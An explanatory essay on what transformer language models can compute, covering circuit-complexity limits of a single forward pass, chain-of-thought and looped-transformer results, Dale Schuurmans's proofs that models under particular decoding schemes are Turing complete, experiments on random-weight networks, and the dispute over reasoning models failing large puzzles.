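# Dale Schuurmans on language models as general-purpose computers

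## What a transformer can compute in one pass, and what written steps add

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Dale Schuurmans, a computer scientist with posts at the University of Alberta and Google DeepMind, says such a program is also a computer in the full sense, a machine that can carry out any algorithm. His proofs concern models that keep writing and rereading text. He also co-wrote, with Jason Wei and others, the 2022 paper on chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Other theorists have studied the transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all current language models, and their results differ sharply depending on whether the model may write anything down before it answers.

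### The model and the machines

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, attention gives every position a weighted average of the vectors at other positions (in current language models, only earlier ones), and a small feedforward network then transforms each position's vector separately. One run through all the layers, called a forward pass, produces a probability for every possible next token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable one. To generate more than one token, the software appends the new token to the input and runs the model again. This loop is called autoregressive decoding, and a chain of thought is text that the loop produces on the way to an answer. The context window is the amount of text the model can read in one pass.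 *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) gives 256,000 tokens as an example.

Theorists compare the transformer with older, simpler machines. A finite automaton has a fixed list of states and a table that gives the next state for each combination of state and input symbol. It reads its input once, from left to right, and its only memory is its current state. A Turing machine also has a finite table, but it adds an unbounded tape. At each step, the table uses the current state and the symbol under the machine's head to determine the new state, the symbol to write and the direction in which the head moves. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that one such machine can simulate any other, given a description of that machine on its tape. Any system that can simulate every Turing machine, given enough time and memory, is computationally universal, or Turing complete. According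 to the Church-Turing thesis, a Turing machine can carry out every procedure that a person could by following explicit rules. It is a thesis rather than a theorem because "procedure" is an informal notion, but if it holds, no device can compute more than a universal one, though some may compute faster.

### Why one pass stays shallow

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates that each compute a simple function of their inputs, such as AND, OR or NOT. A circuit's size is how many gates it has, and its depth is the largest number of gates that a signal can pass through on its way to the output. Gates at the same level can operate at the same time, so depth measures how long the computation takes on unlimited parallel hardware. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve using these gates and majority gates, which output 1 when more than half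 of their inputs are 1. A circuit for a million input bits can have many more gates than one for a hundred, as long as it stays within the same depth limit.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a forward pass can compute only functions in TC0. They assume that every number inside the model has at most c·log n bits, where n is the length of the input and c is a constant. For a million tokens, log n is about 20, so each number has at most a small multiple of 20 bits. That is enough to identify any position in the input but too little to store the whole input in one vector.

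The proof goes through the model layer by layer. A function of c·log n bits has a truth table of 2^(c·log n) = n^c rows, so a circuit of polynomial size and depth 3 can hold the entire table. Such lookups cover every small operation: the similarity score between two positions, the weighting of a vector, and the feedforward network. The one large operation is the sum in attention, which runs over all n positions. A circuit with majority gates can add n numbers of this size at a constant depth s. Each layer needs three lookups and two sums, one to normalise the attention weights and one to average the vectors, so it has depth 9 + 2s. With d layers and one more lookup to encode the input, the total depth is 3 + (9 + 2s)·d, which does not depend on n. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that the limit is a consequence of parallelism. Transformers train quickly because they process all positions at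 once, and any equally parallel design would probably have the same limit.

The theorem is more certain than any claim that a problem lies outside TC0, because each such claim depends on the assumption that TC0 is strictly smaller than some later class in the sequence TC0, NC1, L, NL, P, NP. Each class in this sequence contains the one before it. NC1 contains the problems solved by circuits of two-input gates whose depth grows with the logarithm of n. L and NL contain the problems that need only logarithmic memory, NL for machines that may guess. P contains the problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those whose solutions it can check in polynomial time.

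| Problem | One pass cannot solve it at every length if |
|---|---|
| Simulating an arbitrary finite automaton | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Deciding whether a directed graph has a path between two points | TC0 ≠ NL |
| Solving linear equations; satisfying a set of simple if-then rules (Horn clauses); deciding whether a given context-free grammar generates a given string | TC0 ≠ P, which follows from L ≠ P |
| Satisfying an arbitrary logical formula | TC0 ≠ NP |

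A proof of the first condition would settle the other three. In August 2026 Kolaitis and Sengupta listed the question whether TC0 equals P as open. A proof of either TC0 ≠ NC1 or L ≠ P would have answered it, so both were unproved at that time. AI systems have produced many complexity results since then, but the most prominent ones concern other questions. *Open No More* (2026), by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, reported OpenAI's October proof that randomness adds no power to computation with logarithmic memory. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a blog post of 24 November, he called Anthropic's proof of an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP the most important complexity result of the year so far. He probably would not have ranked it first if someone had already separated L from P. P versus NP itself was still open on 3 December, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy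 Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). So the conditions in the table are very probably still unproved, though most theorists believe them.

Limits on weaker models can be proved without any unproven assumption. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that if the numbers in the model keep a fixed number of bits however long the input grows, one pass can compute only what AC0 circuits can, where AC0 is the version of TC0 without majority gates. These circuits provably cannot determine whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s.

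All of these limits concern solving a problem exactly at every input length. A model may well solve short instances, as Merrill and Sabharwal point out. Their theorem also does not cover models that can read their own earlier output.

### Five cups

Five cups labelled A to E sit in a row, and each step swaps two of them. The task is to name the arrangement after n swaps. Starting from ABCDE, swapping places 1 and 2 gives BACDE, then swapping places 2 and 5 gives BECDA, and then swapping places 1 and 3 gives CEBDA. A finite automaton can do this with 120 states, one for each arrangement, and a table of 1,200 entries, one for each of the ten possible swaps from each state.

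In mathematical terms, this task is the composition of permutations of five objects. David Barrington proved in 1986 that every problem in NC1 reduces to it. A constant-depth circuit that could follow the cups through any number of swaps would therefore mean that TC0 and NC1 are the same class. Barrington's inputs are arbitrary rearrangements, but any rearrangement of five cups takes at most four swaps, so restricting the inputs to swaps does not make the problem easier. The result needs at least five cups because the permutations of four objects form a solvable group, and constant-depth solutions exist for solvable groups.

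A solver can combine a series of n swaps in parallel. It merges swaps 1 and 2 into a single rearrangement, merges 3 and 4 at the same time, then merges the results, and finishes after about log n rounds. This is why the problem lies in NC1, and why a transformer with more layers can follow a longer series. But the number of rounds grows with n, while any given model has a fixed number of layers, so the method should fail once the series is long enough.

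If the model writes down the arrangement after each swap, each forward pass has to find the last arrangement and the next swap in the text, then look up one entry in a table of 1,200. This takes the same small amount of work at the three-thousandth swap as at the third. The depth of the computation grows with the text, by one pass per token, while the model doesn't change.

### What a given number of steps buys

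Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, gave lower and upper bounds on what a transformer can compute when it writes t tokens before its answer. Such a transformer can do whatever a Turing machine does in t steps. A Turing machine can simulate the transformer on an input of length n in time of about t² + n², up to logarithmic factors, or in memory of about t + log n.

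In their construction, each written token records one step of the Turing machine: the new state, the symbol it writes and the direction its head moves. The text contains no copy of the tape. To find the symbol under the head, the model first uses attention to add up all earlier movements, which gives the head's position. It then finds the most recent step at which the head was there and takes the symbol from that token.

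- With a logarithmic number of steps the model gains almost nothing. Merrill and Sabharwal placed it within L and knew of no concrete problem where so short a chain would help. Li and colleagues showed that, with fixed-point numbers, it does not leave TC0 at all. There are only polynomially many possible chains of that length, so a circuit can try every one in parallel and keep the consistent one.
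- With a linear number of steps the model can simulate every finite automaton, the cups included, and can solve anything that a Turing machine solves in linear time. A quadratic number is enough for paths in directed graphs.
- With a polynomial number of steps the model solves exactly the problems in P. Merrill and Sabharwal add that so many passes through a large transformer would probably be intractable in practice.

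A transformer can simulate every Turing machine if there is no limit on the length of its chain. Jorge Pérez and colleagues proved a version of this in 2019, but their proof relied on numbers of infinite precision, which no hardware offers, and a non-standard form of attention. The 2023 construction needs only logarithmic precision, but it still idealises attention and changes the normalisation step inside each layer. Kolaitis and Sengupta credit a 2026 paper by Hongjian Jiang and colleagues with the proof for softmax attention, the kind used in practice, also at logarithmic precision.

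Li and colleagues proved that a model with a fixed number of bits per number and T written steps can evaluate any circuit of T gates, at one gate per token. Their proof needs vectors whose length grows with the logarithm of n, and it allows different weights for each input length. Schuurmans's proofs of 2023 and 2024 are about models that, like actual ones, have one set of weights, vectors of fixed length and a fixed window.

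Work from 2025 and 2026 has asked whether a method that takes less computation can replace the chain of thought. One candidate is padding, which adds filler tokens whose content is fixed in advance. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) showed that padding adds width to the computation but no depth, so it can help only with problems that can be solved in parallel. A looped transformer can do more because it runs the same block of layers repeatedly over the whole input, which lets its depth grow with the input. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites proofs that a looped transformer can match any deterministic chain of thought using as many iterations as the chain has steps, and can do strictly more than a chain when both are limited to a logarithmic number of steps. The cup example makes this plausible, because a logarithmic number of rounds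 is enough if each round merges swaps everywhere at once, whereas a logarithmic number of written tokens adds only a few symbols.

Researchers have also proved lower bounds on chain length. He and colleagues define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that constant-depth circuits can reach on it. They proved that no constant-depth computation can produce, even approximately, a chain that lifts a model above this ceiling. The chain's tokens must build on one another over a number of rounds that grows with the input, so no training method can compress the reasoning for such a task into a few tokens. For models with idealised "hard" attention, Alireza Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues have worked out minimum chain lengths for a range of standard algorithmic problems.

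### The cups in the laboratory

Li and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on four tasks. Addition modulo a fixed number can be done in parallel. The other three tasks are serial under standard assumptions: composing permutations of five objects, repeatedly squaring a number modulo a prime, and evaluating a Boolean circuit. The models had vectors of 512 numbers and eight attention heads, and the researchers varied the number of layers. Training ran for a million steps, with 64 fresh examples per step.

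Each task came in three versions. In the first, the model learned only from final answers. In the second, it learned to write a chain of intermediate results, which it could read back. In the third, called "hint", it got the intermediate results as training targets at each position but could not read them back, so it had the same information about the task without the extra serial steps. The hint models did worse than the chain models on the serial tasks, especially when they had few layers, which suggests that chains do more than provide extra information during training. On permutations, accuracy without a chain was mostly about 20 percent, the rate expected from guessing a number from 1 to 5. The researchers scored the chain models on the probability of predicting every token of a correct chain, which if anything understates how often the final answer would be right.

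Schuurmans and colleagues ran a closer test in 2026 with the 60 even permutations of five objects, where a blind guess has an accuracy of 1/60, or 0.0167. Their ceiling for this task is no better than guessing, which can be true only if TC0 and NC1 differ. Models that wrote a running product after each element reached 1.000 accuracy at every length up to 128. When the researchers replaced the finished chain with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 0.015 and 0.019. Models without a chain could follow only the first 8 or so elements of a series with two layers, about 30 with four and about 110 with eight. Doubling the layers therefore roughly quadrupled the reach, which is faster than linear growth but much slower than the exponential growth that full parallel merging would allow. For a given number of layers, the reach levelled off as the input became longer.

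### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

The TC0 bound holds for every setting of the weights, so it also holds for trained models. The constructions, however, show only that suitable weights exist. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their own result does not imply that a transformer can learn to use its intermediate steps well. A separate theory addresses what transformers can learn through training.

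Experiments by He and colleagues show how wide the gap can be between what a transformer can compute and what it learns in training. One task uses a solvable group, so a constant-depth circuit for it exists, but models without a chain reached only 1/4 accuracy on inputs of 128 elements because training did not find that circuit. In another test, the chain recorded only every k-th running product. Four layers can follow about 30 elements in one pass, so the model should handle small k easily. Accuracy still stayed at chance with every such chain, more likely because of the training than the architecture.

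Larger models show the gap too. He and colleagues gave the same permutation task in words, as rotations of an object, to Qwen3 models, a 2025 family with public weights that is well behind the best systems of late 2026. When it could write a full chain, the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, got 62 percent right for four rotations and 29 percent for eight. Beyond eight, no model in the family exceeded 7.5 percent, although a dozen short lines would be enough to solve the problem. Without a chain, every model scored 3 percent or less, including on versions of the task that constant-depth circuits can solve. Their failure without a chain is therefore not evidence for the TC0 bound, because they also failed on versions that the bound does not rule out.

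## 2023 and 2024: two proofs that an existing model can simulate any computer

Schuurmans wanted a result about an already trained model, not about weights chosen for a proof. A deterministic model that reads at most, say, 4,096 tokens has only finitely many possible inputs, so it is equivalent to a finite automaton. But a finite automaton that controls an unbounded memory can be a Turing machine. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2023), Schuurmans therefore attached a memory to Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, and tested whether the model could control it.

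### A model as the processor

The memory is a Python dictionary, which stores a value under each name. A short program passes text between the dictionary and the model using regular expressions, which are patterns for finding and replacing text. One dictionary entry, called op, holds the next prompt. In each cycle the program fetches this prompt, fills in any stored values it refers to, and sends it to the model. It then searches the reply for assignments and increments and applies them to the dictionary. The cycle repeats until op contains the word "halt".

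Schuurmans used this setup to run U15,2, a universal Turing machine that Neary and Woods published in 2009. It has 15 states, A to O, and two tape symbols, 0 and 1. Each tape cell is a dictionary entry named by a number, and the entry i stores the position of the head. Each state is one prompt. In state A, the machine leaves the symbol unchanged and moves right, then goes to state B if the symbol was a 0 or stays in A if it was a 1. The prompt for A first sets the variable result to the reply for a 0. A conditional then replaces this with the reply for a 1 if the symbol under the head is 1. The prompt ends with a request for the final value of result.

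Suppose the head is at cell 42, which contains a 1. The prompt refers to the current symbol as `@[@[i]]`. The program turns this into `@[42]` and then into 1, so the model receives the condition `1==1`. The correct reply is `op="%[A]" %[i]="1" i+=1`. The program replaces `%[A]` with the prompt for state A and `%[i]` with 42, writes a 1 into cell 42 and increases i to 43. If the cell had contained a 0, the model would have received `0==1`, and the correct reply would have loaded the prompt for state B.

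The prompt contains one tape symbol and no cell number, so it depends only on the state and the symbol, and every possible prompt can be checked. Fifteen states and two symbols give 30 combinations, but state F does the same thing for both symbols, which leaves 29 different prompts. Schuurmans ran all 29 with greedy decoding, and the model gave the right reply every time. No other prompt can come up, so these checks prove that the simulation stays correct for any number of steps.

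In the paper's discussion, he describes the model's behaviour as brittle, and not every model he tried succeeded. Compact prompts seemed essential. Conditionals were the biggest problem. He could not get reliable answers to if-then-else statements, so each prompt sets a default and then overrides it. A smaller universal machine with 6 states and 4 symbols would have needed three conditionals in a row for each state. He could make that work only by adding extra states, which made the construction much harder to follow. The model also had considerable help from the 13 solved examples that began every prompt. Each was one of the 29 test cases with its answer, so only 16 cases were new to the model.

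### How much the parser did

The model only chooses between two texts, depending on whether the condition reads `0==1` or `1==1`. The program looks up the symbol, updates the head position, writes to the tape and loads the next prompt. Schuurmans anticipated the objection that the program might be the real computer, and restricted the program to operations a finite automaton can perform.

That restriction protects the result less than it seems to, because a Turing machine is itself a finite-state program attached to an unbounded memory. Suppose someone stored the two replies for state A under the names A0 and A1. With one more level of nesting than Schuurmans used, the same substitution patterns could select the right reply, and a program that merely repeated its prompt could serve as the model. Schuurmans later accepted the objection. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally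 Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) wrote that the parsers weaken the earlier result because they "offload computational responsibility from the language model".

### Decoding as a queue

The 2024 proof uses neither the parser nor the dictionary. The only memory is the text, which can be much longer than the window. In ordinary autoregressive decoding, the window covers the most recent tokens, so earlier ones eventually drop out of it for good. In extended autoregressive decoding, the window begins at the start of the string. At each step, the model reads the window, the software appends the reply to the far end of the string, and the window moves forward by one symbol. The window eventually reaches the model's own output, so the model reads everything at least once. A reply can have more than one symbol and ends when the model produces a halt token, which the software discards.

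In 1963, Hao Wang described a machine of this kind, the Lag system. It has a finite list of rules, each with a pattern of N symbols and an output. At each step it finds the rule whose pattern matches the first N symbols of its string, appends that rule's output to the end, and deletes the first symbol. Any deterministic model with a window of N symbols is equivalent to a Lag system that has one rule for each possible window, with the model's reply as the output. The two produce the same outputs at every step, although the Lag system deletes a symbol where the decoder only moves past it. To prove that a model is universal, one must instead find a universal Lag system whose rules the model carries out correctly.

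A Lag system that simply copies its first symbol to the end rotates its string like a ring. To imitate a Turing machine, it also has to move a tape head in both directions, and it can record the head's position only by marking symbols in the string. Schuurmans and colleagues use a window of two symbols, and nearly all their rules replace the first of the two with a single new symbol. Three kinds of rule move a mark one place to the left:

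- If neither symbol has a mark, copy the first one to the end.
- If the second symbol has the mark L, copy the first one and give it the mark l, for a completed move.
- If the first symbol has the mark L, copy it without the mark.

Here are the rules at work on the string a b c d, with the mark on c:

| Step | Window | Appended | String afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | a b c(L) d |
| 1 | a b | a | b c(L) d a |
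| 2 | b c(L) | b(l) | c(L) d a b(l) |
| 3 | c(L) d | c | d a b(l) c |

After three steps the mark is on b, the left neighbour of c, and one more rotation brings a back to the front. In the full simulation, each symbol of the Lag system combines a tape symbol, the machine's state if the head is there, and a mark. A left move on a string of n symbols takes 2n steps, or two trips round the ring: one to write the new tape symbol and set the mark, and one to move the mark.

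### Why a right move is so slow

When a rule rewrites a symbol, the window also contains the symbol's right neighbour, so a mark can pass from that neighbour to the symbol. The left neighbour has already moved to the end of the string, so marks can only move left. To end up one place to the right, a mark has to go almost all the way round the ring, and the rules have no counter for determining when it has arrived.

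Schuurmans and colleagues solve this with marks that move at different speeds, which they compare to the hands of a clock. One mark stays at the starting cell. A fast mark circles the ring, and a slow mark moves one place each time the fast one passes. When the slow mark appears immediately to the right of the starting cell, a final mark travels round the ring and fixes the head there. One circuit of the fast mark takes n(n−1) steps and the slow mark needs n−1 circuits, so the total, with some overhead, is n(n−1)² + 3n steps.

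| Symbols in the string | Steps for one left move | Steps for one right move |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 48 |
| 10 | 20 | 840 |
| 100 | 200 | 980,400 |

Every step is a call to the language model. A thousand moves to the right on a string of 100 symbols would take nearly a billion calls. This doesn't change what the system can compute in principle, but it makes the method impractical for computing anything.

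Other constructions need far fewer steps. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) also treats the text as a queue, but needs only on the order of s steps to simulate each step of a Turing machine that uses s tape cells. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, 2025) reduces this to s^c, where c can be as close to zero as one likes if the model has enough attention heads and layers. Both proofs use weights designed for the purpose and a window that grows with the tape, so neither applies directly to an existing model.

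### 2,027 rules in one prompt

For U15,2 the construction gives a Lag system with 2,027 rules over 262 symbols. Schuurmans and colleagues gave each symbol a two-token code and built a system prompt, a fixed text that precedes every input, from copies of the full rule list. At each step the software adds the next two symbols of the string to this prompt, and the model replies with one or two new symbols. They tested gemini-1.5-pro-001, a 2024 Google model, with greedy decoding and fixed random seeds. After some experimentation they found a single system prompt with which the model executed all 2,027 rules correctly. As in 2023, checking this finite set of rules is enough to cover computations of any length.

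The model's task is again simple, since it only has to find a pair of symbols in a list and copy what follows. But the software no longer does the kind of computing that weakened the first proof. It appends the model's reply, moves the window and checks for the signal to stop. A person or another program still has to translate the algorithm and its input into a starting string for U15,2, as with any machine that simulates others.

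### One extra symbol

Only 16 of the 2,027 rules append two symbols. Without them, each step would delete one symbol and append one, so the string would never change length. The system would then be no more powerful than a linear bounded automaton, a Turing machine that can use only the part of the tape its input occupies. A string of fixed length can hold only finitely many different contents, so after enough steps the machine has either stopped or returned to an earlier configuration and will run forever. An algorithm can therefore determine whether such a machine ever stops. No algorithm can do this for all Turing machines, so a system whose string never grows cannot be universal.

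The 16 rules apply when the head has moved onto the marker at the end of the string. They replace the marker with a blank cell and a new marker, which makes the string one symbol longer. This adds n steps to the right move and gives the machine as much tape as it needs.

Rules this short fit into a k-gram model, a very old kind of language model that predicts each symbol from the k−1 symbols before it and can be stored as a lookup table. A rule with two symbols in and one out is a 3-gram, and a rule with two in and two out is a 4-gram. Schuurmans and colleagues conclude that a 4-gram table under extended decoding can simulate any Turing machine. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, an online essay about systems that turned out to be universal by accident, says that universality will appear in almost any reasonably complex system unless someone actively prevents it. Universality is therefore a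 low bar, and by this measure Gemini is no more powerful than a table with 2,027 lines. With Gemini, though, a user can install the table by writing it into a prompt.

### Does anyone run a model this way?

In the abstract of a Stanford talk, *Computing and Planning with Large Generative Models* (2024), Schuurmans describes language models as provably "Turing complete in natural deployments", which seems too generous. The 2024 paper defends its decoding method on the grounds that it matches ordinary decoding whenever the input fits in the window. But the proof uses a window of two symbols and requires a string of at least three, so the simulation never meets that condition. In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026), Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans add that the halt token is standard practice, because deployed models already end their replies with one. That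 is a fair defence of the two-symbol outputs, but not of starting the window at the beginning of the string while appending output at the far end.

In ordinary decoding, the next token depends only on the last N tokens, so a model with a fixed window remains a finite automaton however long it writes. Li and Wang show in the first of their two papers that, when the window is at least as long as the input, a fixed-size transformer can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with a tape of about the window's length.

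Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, compare what a fixed transformer can do under different ways of handling text that does not fit into its window:

| Treatment of long text | Power of the whole system |
|---|---|
| The model replaces earlier text with a summary | At most a finite automaton |
| The window slides from the start, and each step appends one symbol | A Turing machine with a tape proportional to the input |
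| The same, but a step may append two symbols | A full Turing machine |
| The model reads and writes an outside memory | A full Turing machine |

Coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex summarize their context when it fills up. A system that relies on summaries alone cannot check whether two arbitrarily long strings are equal. But these assistants can usually run programs too, and any system that can call a Python interpreter is universal, whatever its model can do.

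Cui and colleagues treat Schuurmans's two papers as exceptions because the papers keep the model fixed, while most other proofs are about a family of models whose window or precision grows with the input. The researchers conclude that how a system handles long text affects its computational power more than the transformer does. The 4-gram result also suggests this.

A related objection is that the unbounded string sits outside the model. Lewandowski and colleagues reply that the simulation needs no other memory. Ordinary computers also keep their memory outside the processor, and a laptop with a fixed amount of memory is, strictly speaking, a finite automaton too. People still call the laptop universal because they could add memory without redesigning the processor, and the string can likewise grow without changes to the model. But the universal machine is then the model together with its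 string and the loop that connects them. Schuurmans and colleagues call gemini-1.5-pro-001 "already a general purpose computer", which is true in the sense that a processor is one.

### Determinism and probability

Both proofs depend on greedy decoding. A check of 2,027 rules covers all future steps only if the same input always produces the same output. With random sampling, any step can go wrong, and nothing in the construction would repair the string afterwards. An error rate of one in a million would leave about a 38 percent chance of completing a single right move on 100 symbols. This limits the result but doesn't undermine it, because users can choose greedy decoding. Lewandowski and colleagues repeated the proof, with a more compact set of 1,857 rules, on Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct, whose weights are public, so other researchers can run the check themselves.

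In *On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024), Nowak, Svete and colleagues regard the usual comparison with Turing machines as a category error, because a Turing machine decides whether a string belongs to a set, while a language model assigns probabilities to strings. The simulations also write extra symbols, such as machine states, that are not part of the answer.

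Nowak and colleagues address this by comparing language models with probabilistic Turing machines, which choose their transitions at random and so also define a distribution over strings. They prove that transformers with a chain of thought can represent the same distributions as these machines, once a simple finite-state program deletes the intermediate steps from the model's text. The proof requires numerical precision that grows with the length of the computation, and it shows only that suitable weights exist.

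The objection is weak against Schuurmans's proofs because, under greedy decoding, the model computes a function, which can properly be compared with a deterministic Turing machine. However, his theorems therefore apply to the model only under greedy decoding, not to the distribution over texts that it learned in training.

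## January 2026: untrained models, and the claim that failures are failures of prompting

Schuurmans and colleagues ended their 2024 paper with a conjecture they called "admittedly extreme". They suggested that a language model with random weights is, with probability close to 1, already a universal computer, and that training on human text only makes its inputs and outputs understandable to people. They could neither prove nor refute this. Lewandowski and colleagues tested the conjecture in January 2026.

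### Two experiments with 1,857 rules

Both of their experiments use the rule-by-rule check from the 2024 paper, which they call proof-of-simulation. Their more compact Lag system has 1,857 rules over 249 symbols.

The first experiment used a trained model. The researchers had already found a suitable prompt for Gemini-1.5-Pro-002, but nobody can check that result because Google has since retired the model, so they switched to Llama 4. They used an automated search to write the system prompt by trial and error, combining a plain description of the task with feedback about the rules Llama had got wrong. The final prompt contains the whole rule list, and with it Llama executed every rule correctly. To check this independently, someone would need the prompt and Llama's public weights. Lewandowski and colleagues promise to release the prompt and a verification script, but their paper links to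 neither. Neither experiment seems to have a published critique yet.

A random network has not been trained on text, so it cannot follow a written prompt. For the second experiment, the researchers therefore trained a codebook that pairs each symbol of the Lag system with its own vector. A small network called the encoder assigns these vectors. The random network takes the vectors of two symbols and produces a new vector, which the software rounds to the nearest entry in the codebook. A second small network, the decoder, turns this entry back into a symbol. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder until the output is correct for every rule, but does not change the weights of the random network.

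Lewandowski and colleagues tried three architectures:

- an attention network with eight heads
- a recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time and carries a hidden state forward
- a "meta network", which keeps its state in the weights of a small linear network and updates them by gradient descent as it reads.

A single number, the dimension, sets the size of the inputs, the outputs and everything in between. Each architecture needed a minimum size. At dimension 64, every run with 30 random initialisations found a working codebook within the limit of 20,000 training iterations, and the fastest runs needed about 1,000.

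Thirty successes in thirty runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The networks were also tiny compared with any real language model. So the experiment supports the conjecture but does not establish "probability nearly 1".

### How much of the computing does the codebook do?

Perhaps the result comes mostly from the trained codebook, and the random network contributes little. At dimension 64, the codebook has about 16,000 adjustable numbers for the 249 symbols and the halt token. It has to satisfy only 1,857 rules, so it seems to have plenty of room to store the answers.

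However, the codebook translates one symbol at a time, so a symbol gets the same vector whatever its neighbour is. The correct output depends on both symbols, and only the frozen network combines their vectors.

An experiment by Zhong and Andreas (2024) gives a rough idea of how much a codebook can store. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, they froze the inner layers of random transformers and trained only the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens. One task was to memorise an arbitrary third number for each pair of numbers. The frozen model stored 0.41 bits per trained parameter, compared with 2.88 for a fully trained one. At 0.41 bits each, a codebook of 16,000 numbers would hold about 6,600 bits, less than half of the roughly 14,800 needed for an arbitrary table of 1,857 outputs, each chosen from 250 symbols.

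By this measure the codebook could not store an arbitrary table of that size, but the actual table is very regular. A short procedure generates it from the 29 transitions of U15,2, and many of its rules copy the first symbol. The codebook can presumably place related symbols near each other, so that one generic way of mixing two vectors works for hundreds of rules. Fitting codebooks to random tables of the same size would be a good control. If that worked too, the original success would be little evidence about the network.

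The result still holds despite the objection. Once fitted, the codebook stays fixed, and each new algorithm goes into the starting string, so running a different program requires no retraining. But the objection does make the word "untrained" less accurate. In an ordinary language model, the embeddings are part of the weights, and the encoder serves the same purpose here. The experiment shows that a network with trained embeddings and random inner weights can be universal. A user who can only type tokens into a fully random model cannot choose the vectors.

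In *Fixed Universal Transformers*, Liu, Andoni and Hsu (2026) prove a related and in some ways stronger result. With probability 1, a transformer with random inner weights can reproduce every transformer of a given size exactly, if its vectors are long enough and someone chooses the right embedding for each target. In their construction, the embedding contains a description of the target model and so acts as the program. The proof covers attention, residual connections and gated feedforward layers, but not standard layer normalisation.

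Their construction also needs very long vectors, because the required length grows with the number of heads raised to the power of the number of layers. A target with eight heads and twelve layers requires at least 8^12, or about 69 billion, numbers per token. They prove that any method that copies the target's attention patterns needs at least the square root of that, about 262,000.

Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, reach a similar conclusion for a single random attention layer. It can approximate any function in a broad class of continuous functions, given the right soft prompt, which is a series of freely chosen vectors used in place of words. They find these vectors by solving linear equations. They note that finding a prompt made of words requires a discrete search, which is much harder.

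### Programmability and the three ages

Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training makes a model more programmable but adds no computational power. By programmability they mean how easily someone can find a prompt that makes the model do a wanted computation. A trained model accepts instructions in English, while an untrained one needs a specially fitted codebook. They interpret worked examples, chain of thought and post-training as further ways to make a model more programmable. In their account, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers trains a model to search for better prompts by itself. Schuurmans (2025) had already distinguished between what a model can compute and the means of eliciting it, in the abstract of a talk titled *Language Models and Computation*.

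This leads them to divide the history of computing into three ages:

| Age | Processor | Memory | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human computation | A person | Paper | A book |
| Formal computation, the past 80 years | A digital processor | Random access memory | A program |
| Language model computation | A language model | A string of text | A prompt |

In the second age, people needed years of training to write exact instructions. Lewandowski and colleagues believe a third age is now beginning, in which users can say what they want without saying how to get it. That is a big change, but the universality proof does not demonstrate it, because the prompt for Llama spells out all 1,857 rules, much as a program would.

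Training also does more than provide an interface. Zhong and Andreas found that random transformers with vectors of 1,024 numbers solved four simple tasks perfectly, including addition and matching parentheses. With vectors of 16 numbers, the random model scored 1.3 percent on modular addition, while a fully trained one scored 97.2 percent. When they trained the embeddings of random models on children's stories, the models produced grammatical but largely nonsensical text. Training the inner weights therefore greatly increases what a model of a given size can store and do. The claim of "no additional power" is true only in the sense that nothing can compute more than a universal machine with unlimited time and memory.

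### Failures at puzzles

Lewandowski and colleagues also use universality to answer sceptics. They cite Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that language models can't plan, and Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues, who questioned the models' mathematical reasoning in 2025. Lewandowski and colleagues write that, because the models are universal, such failures "cannot properly be attributed to inherent computational limitations". In their view, the failures show that nobody has found a prompt that elicits the right computation.

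The first half of this is right, though it doesn't require universality. Any benchmark contains finitely many problems, and a lookup table could answer them all, so a model's failure on one can't show that the answers are beyond computation. The second half is much weaker. A 4-gram table is also universal under the same decoding method, and it would be odd to blame its failure at mathematics on poor prompting. The proof guarantees that a suitable prompt exists, but that prompt is an encoded algorithm, so only someone who already has the algorithm can write it. A sceptic about planning usually wants to know whether the model can work out a solution itself.

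The best-known dispute of this kind began with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), an Apple paper that tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size could be varied. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of n disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves. The models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, could write up to 64,000 tokens and made 25 attempts at each size. Accuracy fell to nearly zero once a puzzle was large enough. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models began to fail at about eight disks, or 255 moves. As puzzles approached the size where accuracy collapsed, the models wrote less, although they had plenty of tokens left.

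The researchers also put the solution algorithm into the prompt, and performance still collapsed at about the same problem size. This counts against blaming the prompt, since it is hard to think of a more natural way to improve it.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, blamed the experimental design. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under restrictions on who may be left with whom. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the Apple team scored the models as failing those cases. The objection is decisive, but only for those cases.

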